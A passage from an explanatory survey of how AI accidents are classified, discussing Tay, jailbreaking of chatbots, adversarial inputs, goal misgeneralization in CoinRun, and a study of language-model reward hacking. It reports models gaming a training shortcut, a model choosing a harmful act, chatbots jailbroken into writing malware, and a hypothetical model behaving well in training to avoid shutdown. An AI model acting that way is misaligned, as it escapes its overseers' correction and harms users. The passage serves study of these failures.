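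### Tay and other manipulated systems

The Uber, Tesla and Waymo failures were unintentional. The best-known early case of deliberate manipulation is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 to hold playful conversations with young Americans. Users got it to post racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day.

Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, apologized in a company post and blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability in the chatbot Tay. Lee acknowledged that Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one. The company had run a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, in China and wanted to see whether the idea would work in a very different culture. Tay was therefore exposed to both a new environment and people trying to make it fail. It is unclear how much of the behavior Tay had learned, because Microsoft's post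 didn't give a technical account and Tay produced some of the offensive messages by repeating what users dictated.

Nearly a decade later, in October 2025, Hoffmann wrote that most of the attacks in the AI Incident Database had taken place in experiments and had not harmed anyone. For example, security researchers had found flaws in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, that would let an attacker change its responses or leak a developer's data. Other experiments showed that an attacker could make a Tesla on Autopilot accelerate and veer into the oncoming lane.

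In practice, attackers more often tried to get around a chatbot's safeguards, known as jailbreaking. Soon after ChatGPT's release, users found prompts that made it produce violent and discriminatory content and instructions for crimes. Hackers have used similar methods to get several language models to write phishing emails and malware. In jailbreaking, the attacker wants the system's help, and the victims are usually other people.

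Two older cases caused harm through manipulated inputs, though Hoffmann classes them as misuse rather than attacks. Antisemitic groups labeled pictures of portable ovens on wheels "Jewish baby stroller". Google's image search matched words in a query to words beside pictures, and the ovens rose to the top of the results for that phrase because no such product exists. On TikTok, trolls repeatedly reported videos by creators from minority groups, because the platform sometimes removed a video automatically after enough reports. The penalties grew with the number of reports, even if a review later found that a video had broken no rules.

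The image search case fits the robustness category fairly well. The method worked when a search had many genuine results and failed when manipulators supplied nearly all of them. TikTok's system is a weaker fit because it removed videos that many people reported, as it was designed to do. Its weakness was the assumption that a video with many reports is bad. An attack can therefore succeed by exploiting a poor rule, without making the system malfunction.

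### Can an attack be an accident?

Arnold and Toner contrast accidents with misuse, yet one of their robustness scenarios has insurgents painting vehicles to deceive a military targeting aid. They include it because attackers exploit the same fragility that makes systems fail by chance. The result is an accident for the military analysts who act on the aid's output, since they don't intend to strike a school bus.

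This reasoning is strongest when the harmful input could plausibly arise without an attacker. Software that misreads the insurgents' paint might also misread a bus that has an unusual design for innocent reasons. The reasoning is weaker for the finely coordinated pixel changes in laboratory attacks. These almost never occur by chance, so a system could work reliably for years in ordinary conditions and still be vulnerable to them.

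*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes safety from security by intent. It defines safety as avoiding unintended harm despite uncertain inputs, goals, training data or deployment conditions, and security as withstanding deliberate attacks. By these definitions, distribution shift is a safety problem and an adversarial input is a security problem, although CSET calls both robustness failures.

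They mainly argue that the two problems need different defenses, and illustrate this with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can add a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, so that the recipient can detect accidental errors. But an attacker who alters the message can calculate a new checksum, so the sender and recipient need a code that depends on a secret key to detect deliberate changes. Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits supports the point for machine learning, since training on random noise gave almost no protection against adversarial changes of similar size.

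But Lin and colleagues also describe how the categories overlap. An attacker who takes control of a self-driving car can cause a crash, and attackers can exploit a flaw that began as a safety problem. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers count resistance to adversarial inputs as part of AI safety. Some defenses also work against both accidents and attacks. Hoffmann recommends that essential decisions never depend on a single input, which limits the damage from a painted sign as well as from a faulty sensor.

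*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji et al., 2022) takes a middle position. Its taxonomy of AI systems that don't work lists robustness issues and failures under adversarial attack separately, but places both among failures that emerge after deployment. The taxonomy thus treats an attack as a distinct cause while still counting the result as a failure of the system to do its job.

Hoffmann separates attacks from AI failures more sharply, listing attacks under intentional harm and failures under unintentional harm. The distinction is meant to help policymakers see whose behavior to target when there is an attacker. But Hoffmann allows several mechanisms to contribute to one incident, and defines AI failure broadly enough to include any error or malfunction, so an attack that makes a classifier err could count under both headings. Of 200 randomly chosen incidents, 89 involved an AI failure,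 and the totals for all the mechanisms add up to more than 200 because some incidents involved more than one.

Much of the disagreement disappears if an incident record describes the malfunction and the intent separately. The targeting scenario is then a robustness failure that an attacker caused, the Tempe crash includes a robustness failure without an attacker, and the TikTok case is an attack with little or no robustness failure. Recording intent still matters for estimating risk, because an attacker who finds an input that works can reuse and share it, whereas a car's poor handling of glare doesn't make glare more common.

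## Where robustness ends and specification, assurance or misaligned goals begin

In unfamiliar conditions, an AI system can lose the ability to do its job, which is a failure of capability robustness, or it can stay competent but pursue the wrong goal, which is a failure of goal robustness. Failures of goal robustness are hard to place among CSET's three types, because a system that skillfully pursues the wrong goal seems to have a specification problem as well as a robustness problem.

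### Competence and goals

Researchers usually measure robustness as a single quantity, such as the drop in performance between familiar and unfamiliar conditions. *2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) proposed two axes instead, one for capabilities and one for alignment with the intended goal. On this view, more robustness isn't always better, because a system that has the wrong goal in a new situation may do less damage if its capabilities also fail there. Mikulik acknowledged that there was no obvious way yet to measure the two axes separately.

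The idea grew out of Mikulik's work with Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) on *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. The paper is about trained models that themselves search for actions that score well on some objective. Developers choose the training objective, but they don't directly write the one the model ends up with.

Suppose an agent earns a point for reaching a door in a maze, and every door in training is red. An agent that looks for doors and an agent that looks for red things will earn the same score. If the doors are later blue and the maze contains other red objects, the door-seeking agent still succeeds, while the other reliably goes to a red object instead. Hubinger and colleagues called this possibility "a potentially dangerous robustness problem".

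Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system could carry out the intended task under new conditions but behaves as though it had a different goal, one that fitted the training conditions equally well (Shah, Varma and colleagues, *Goal Misgeneralization*, 2022). Because this definition is based on behavior, a system doesn't need an explicit internal objective to fail in this way.

One of their examples shows both kinds of failure in the same agent. The agent earned rewards for visiting colored spheres in the right order, and it learned to follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which was a failure of capability. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it skillfully followed that partner around the obstacles and kept collecting penalties, even though it could observe them.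 It scored far worse than an agent that moved at random.

### The CoinRun experiment

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations. The best known uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't rely on memorizing them. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. In the test, the researchers put it in a random accessible place. The agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level.

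The problem shrank greatly when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. Obstacles and layouts already varied widely across levels, but the coin's position also had to vary for training to distinguish "get the coin" from "go right".

The success rate alone can hide this failure, because an agent running to the right often hits the coin by accident. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The standard agent's skill at avoiding hazards could explain the small difference, and its behavior showed that it wasn't looking for the coin.

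The goal the agent learned is also hard to identify exactly. Training produces both a critic, which estimates how good each situation is, and a part that chooses actions, and the two learned different wrong goals. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave high values to the end of the level, whether or not there was a coin. When they made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic gave the highest value to the spot just before the wall.

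Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal way to tell a wrong goal from incompetence. Write τ for the path that an agent takes. One probability, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$, measures how likely that path is if the agent is pursuing some goal, averaged over many possible goals. The other, $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, measures how likely it is if the agent is following a fixed pattern without a goal. Goal misgeneralization requires a low reward in the new conditions and, on average over the agent's paths,

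$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)>p_{\text{dev}}(\tau).$$

In a small grid world, the method assigned a 99.99% probability of goal-directed behavior to an agent that went to the goal's old location and about 7% to one that got stuck. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments, so the method clarifies the distinction between these failures, but accident investigators can't use it as a test.

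### A language-model version

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) ran a similar experiment on language models in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They trained the models on 1,266 multiple-choice math questions and rewarded correct answers. The correct answer was always option A, so a model could earn the reward either by solving the problem or by just choosing A. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the correct answers in random positions.

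Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, chose A about 99% of the time and got about 26% of the questions right, roughly the same as guessing. When the researchers trained the same model on shuffled answers, it chose A about 33% of the time and got about 67% right.

In 29% of its responses, the model trained on biased answers reached the correct number in its written reasoning but chose a wrong option, compared with 0.2% with shuffled training. A loss of math ability therefore does not fully explain its errors. The habit also affected a very different question, a choice between a harmful act and honest work. The model chose the harmful act in 84% of samples when it was option A, and never when the same text was option B.

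Larger Qwen models mostly resisted the shortcut, but Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell to 31% despite its size. Further training on shuffled answers restored some models but only partly repaired others. The largest Qwen model in the main comparison had 14 billion parameters, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often today's leading models fail this way. "Choose A" is also such a simple goal that some readers may prefer to call it a habit.

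### Robustness failure or specification failure?

The difficulty for CSET's scheme can be put as a short argument:

1. Unfamiliar conditions trigger goal misgeneralization, so it is a robustness failure.
2. The system pursues something other than what its designer intended, so it is a specification failure.
3. The same event therefore belongs to two types.

The first step depends on unfamiliar conditions, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) offers a precise way to describe them. Let α be the share of training situations in which the intended goal and the substitute call for different behavior, and let β be the share of such situations in deployment. Goal misgeneralization is a particular risk when α is close to 0, and a particular concern when β is close to 1. In CoinRun, the researchers raised α just enough to make a large difference by placing the coin randomly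 in 2% of training levels.

An agent's own actions can create the unfamiliar conditions. In another game that Shah and colleagues studied, an agent collected apples and picked up shields against monsters. It trained in episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present. In longer episodes it often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields it no longer needed. Training in episodes of 100 steps solved the problem.

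An agent that runs skillfully through a level but ignores the coin has still "malfunctioned", even though nothing broke down. Arnold and Toner explain robustness as whether a system will "still function as intended" in unfamiliar circumstances, and this agent does not. Their examples also include competent behavior, such as driverless taxis that brake just as they should for a pedestrian, but do so for a face on a bus.

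The second step is weaker. It fits the wording of CSET's definition, but Arnold and Toner then explain that specification problems arise when no simple rule captures everything people want. CoinRun's rule, 10 points for the coin, was simple and correct.

Langosco and colleagues suggest distinguishing specification failures from goal misgeneralization by scoring the system's behavior with the reward function used in training. In a specification failure, the score is high because the system did what the function rewarded. For example, a boat in a racing game earned a high score while going the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats. The score is low in goal misgeneralization, as when an agent trained to collect a coin runs past it and earns nothing.

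This test works only if someone knows what the reward would have been. Shah and colleagues give the example of InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model trained on human preferences, which gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Its training may have contained few harmful questions, so giving an informative answer matched the intended goal. But OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness above harmlessness, so they might have rewarded the advice, in which case the fault lay in the specification. Shah and colleagues left the question open.

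*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) takes a broader view of specification, in which the stand-in for the true objective that a system learns from consists of both a loss function and a data distribution. On this view, putting the coin in the same place every time would be a specification error, even with a correct reward. But CSET's skin-cancer app would also be a specification failure, because its developer chose unrepresentative data. Nearly every failure under distribution shift would then count as a specification failure, and the label would no longer separate a bad objective from a narrow training set.

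Goal misgeneralization is therefore most usefully labeled a robustness failure, with a note that the system stayed competent. Shah and colleagues classify it the same way, as did Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier account of the CoinRun work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* instead presents goal misspecification and goal misgeneralization as two ways a model can become misaligned. These classifications are compatible because the first describes when the failure appears and the second what the system does.

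Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical case that is harder to classify, in which a model has the wrong goal but behaves well in training to avoid being shut down. More varied training might not expose such a model, since it could behave well there too. They suggest examining the model's internal computation, which belongs to what CSET calls assurance.

### Testing the boundary on CSET's scenarios

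Arnold and Toner's fictional accidents present the same difficulty, though none involves mysterious goals. Asking which change would have prevented the harm is a practical way to check their labels.

In one of CSET's specification scenarios, a utility has installed a new version of the power-plant software that caused the earlier blackout. During an unprecedented heat wave, the software constantly adjusts the plants' output to profit from high prices, and in the fifth week dozens of overworked turbines fail. CSET is right to call this a specification failure, even though unusual weather exposed the problem. Training on more heat waves probably wouldn't have helped, because the software was already handling the market well and earning huge profits. It needed a limit on the strain on the turbines, or an objective that included the cost of wear.

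A wildfire scenario is harder to classify. Navigation apps send drivers around an overturned truck and onto side roads that are quiet because the residents have evacuated, and the fire traps the drivers there. CSET calls this a specification failure because the apps' algorithms don't account for fire safety. But a familiar input has also changed meaning, because light traffic normally indicates a good route and here it indicates danger. The apps would need both information about the evacuation and a rule that gives weight to it, since neither would help alone.

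The assurance scenarios overlap with robustness even more. In one, faulty wiring disturbs the heading indicator on a flight into Dallas, and the autopilot banks hard in response. The pilots pull back on the controls, but a stabilization feature weakens their sudden inputs, and the plane crashes into a hotel. An autopilot that recognized the bad signal would have prevented the crash, and controls that let the pilots overrule the autopilot probably would have too. The chemical-plant controller also received bad sensor readings, yet CSET put that accident under robustness. The two scenarios differ mainly in emphasis, since the aircraft one focuses on the pilots' struggle for control.

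In the other case, software that distributes New York's ambulances works well until January 1, when it starts sending calls from all over the city to a few hospitals in Queens. The human dispatchers notice but don't intervene, because the software's strange decisions have always turned out well before. If the new date caused the error, this could be a robustness failure, although a new year is hardly unexpected and an ordinary programming bug is just as plausible. The story doesn't give the cause, but it does show that the dispatchers could have limited the harm, so assurance is the better-supported label.

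More than one repair is often sufficient, so the test can't always produce a single label. In the aircraft case, an investigator should record a robustness failure because of how the autopilot responded and an assurance failure because the pilots couldn't override it. CSETv0 allowed annotators to record both.

### Robustness as a specification

Another objection is that robustness is just one more thing to specify. In *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (2019), Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues at DeepMind define a bug as any behavior inconsistent with a system's specification. Their examples of specifications include obeying the laws of physics, avoiding catastrophic failures and withstanding small changes to the input. For a classifier *f* and an input *x* with correct answer *y*, the last of these is

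$$f(x+\delta)=y\quad\text{for every }\delta\text{ with }\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon.$$

An adversarial image that changes the answer violates this requirement, so it exposes a specification failure in the programmer's sense.

Writing the requirement down can make it possible to prove that a model meets it. Kohli and colleagues describe a method that replaces each number in the input with the range of values it could take, then carries these ranges through the network, layer by layer, to find limits on the outputs. If the correct class still scores highest in the worst case within those limits, no permitted change to the input can alter the answer. Testing with attacks can't give that guarantee, and many models that looked robust against weak attacks had essentially 0% accuracy against stronger ones.

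The objection, however, uses "specification" in a different sense. Kohli and colleagues mean any requirement engineers can check, whereas CSET means the objective the system pursues. If every requirement counts as part of the specification, a harmful objective, a misread sensor and a missing off switch are all specification failures, and the term doesn't help anyone choose a repair.

Engineers can also write requirements only for conditions they foresee. They can easily state a bound on changes to pixels, but listing every way a person might cross a road is much harder, as the Uber crash showed. Kohli and colleagues acknowledge that correct behavior is often difficult to state precisely.

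### Accidents without a single technical cause

A deeper criticism comes from system safety, an engineering discipline that deals with hazards across technology, people and organizations. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies lessons from Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of the field, to AI. One is that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". Another is that accidents involve the whole system of people and machines, and a simple chain of events can't describe them adequately.

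Dobbe's example of predictive policing shows that harm can occur without a malfunction. Developers might remove a measured bias from a model that predicts crime. If officers still make more arrests in neighborhoods they already police heavily, the harm continues, and the new arrest data can bias the next model.

Describing the fatal Tesla crash in Florida in May 2016 only as a robustness failure would leave out problems with the system's design. The car was on Autopilot and didn't brake for a truck crossing the highway. Tesla pointed out that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the truck's white side against a bright sky, which suggests a robustness failure. The NTSB found that Tesla had not designed the system to identify crossing trucks, and that its design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. Dobbe concludes that Tesla needed to prevent that inattention, and either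 make crossing trucks detectable or restrict where the vision system could operate.

Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, adds that people shouldn't present foreseeable malfunctions as causes of "unintended harms". This warning applies to the word "unexpected" in CSET's definition. A truck crossing a road may be unexpected for the software, but its developer should have expected it, so calling the accident a robustness failure doesn't excuse the developer.

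CSET and DeepMind made fairly modest claims for their scheme, which answers part of the criticism. Arnold and Toner's "often" leaves room for exceptions. Vika (2018), in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*, quotes a passage in which Ortega and Maini called their division a "useful categorisation" and expected their views to evolve. Neither pair claimed that each accident has exactly one cause.

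Arnold and Toner also discuss wider causes separately from the three types: competitive pressure, complex systems, operation too fast for people to intervene, untrained or distracted users, and the use of one model in many places. Someone who read only the type labels for the Uber crash would therefore learn nothing about the company's safety culture.

The best argument for separating the types is that they need different technical repairs. Robustness failures call for more varied training and testing, specification failures for a better objective, and assurance failures for better monitoring and control. Goal misgeneralization mostly supports this argument, since more varied training helped in several of the experiments. But it is hard to know what to vary. Shah and colleagues point out that countless features of the world stay fixed during training, such as the absence of a pandemic, and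 developers can't anticipate every one that might change.

### A four-part alternative

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) divides research into robustness, monitoring, alignment and external safety. Monitoring covers much of what CSET calls assurance, and alignment includes the problem of specifying objectives. External safety has no counterpart among CSET's types. It concerns how people and institutions handle AI systems, including cybersecurity and poor decisions by leaders, so it partly addresses Dobbe's criticism.

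Even with the extra category, it's unclear where wrong goals belong. Hendrycks and colleagues put "competent errors" under robustness, such as when a digital assistant knows how to book a flight but chooses the wrong destination. They put subgoals that displace a system's main objective under alignment, and cite one work in both places. They describe all four problems as interconnected.

They also identify an overlap in the opposite direction from CoinRun. Developers sometimes train one neural network to score how good outcomes are, then train an agent to maximize that score. The agent may find outcomes that the scoring network wrongly rates as excellent, much as an attacker finds an image that fools a classifier. The agent has a specification problem because it is pursuing a flawed measure of what people want, but the flaw comes from a robustness problem in the scoring network, which Hendrycks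 and colleagues recommend making more resistant to adversarial inputs.
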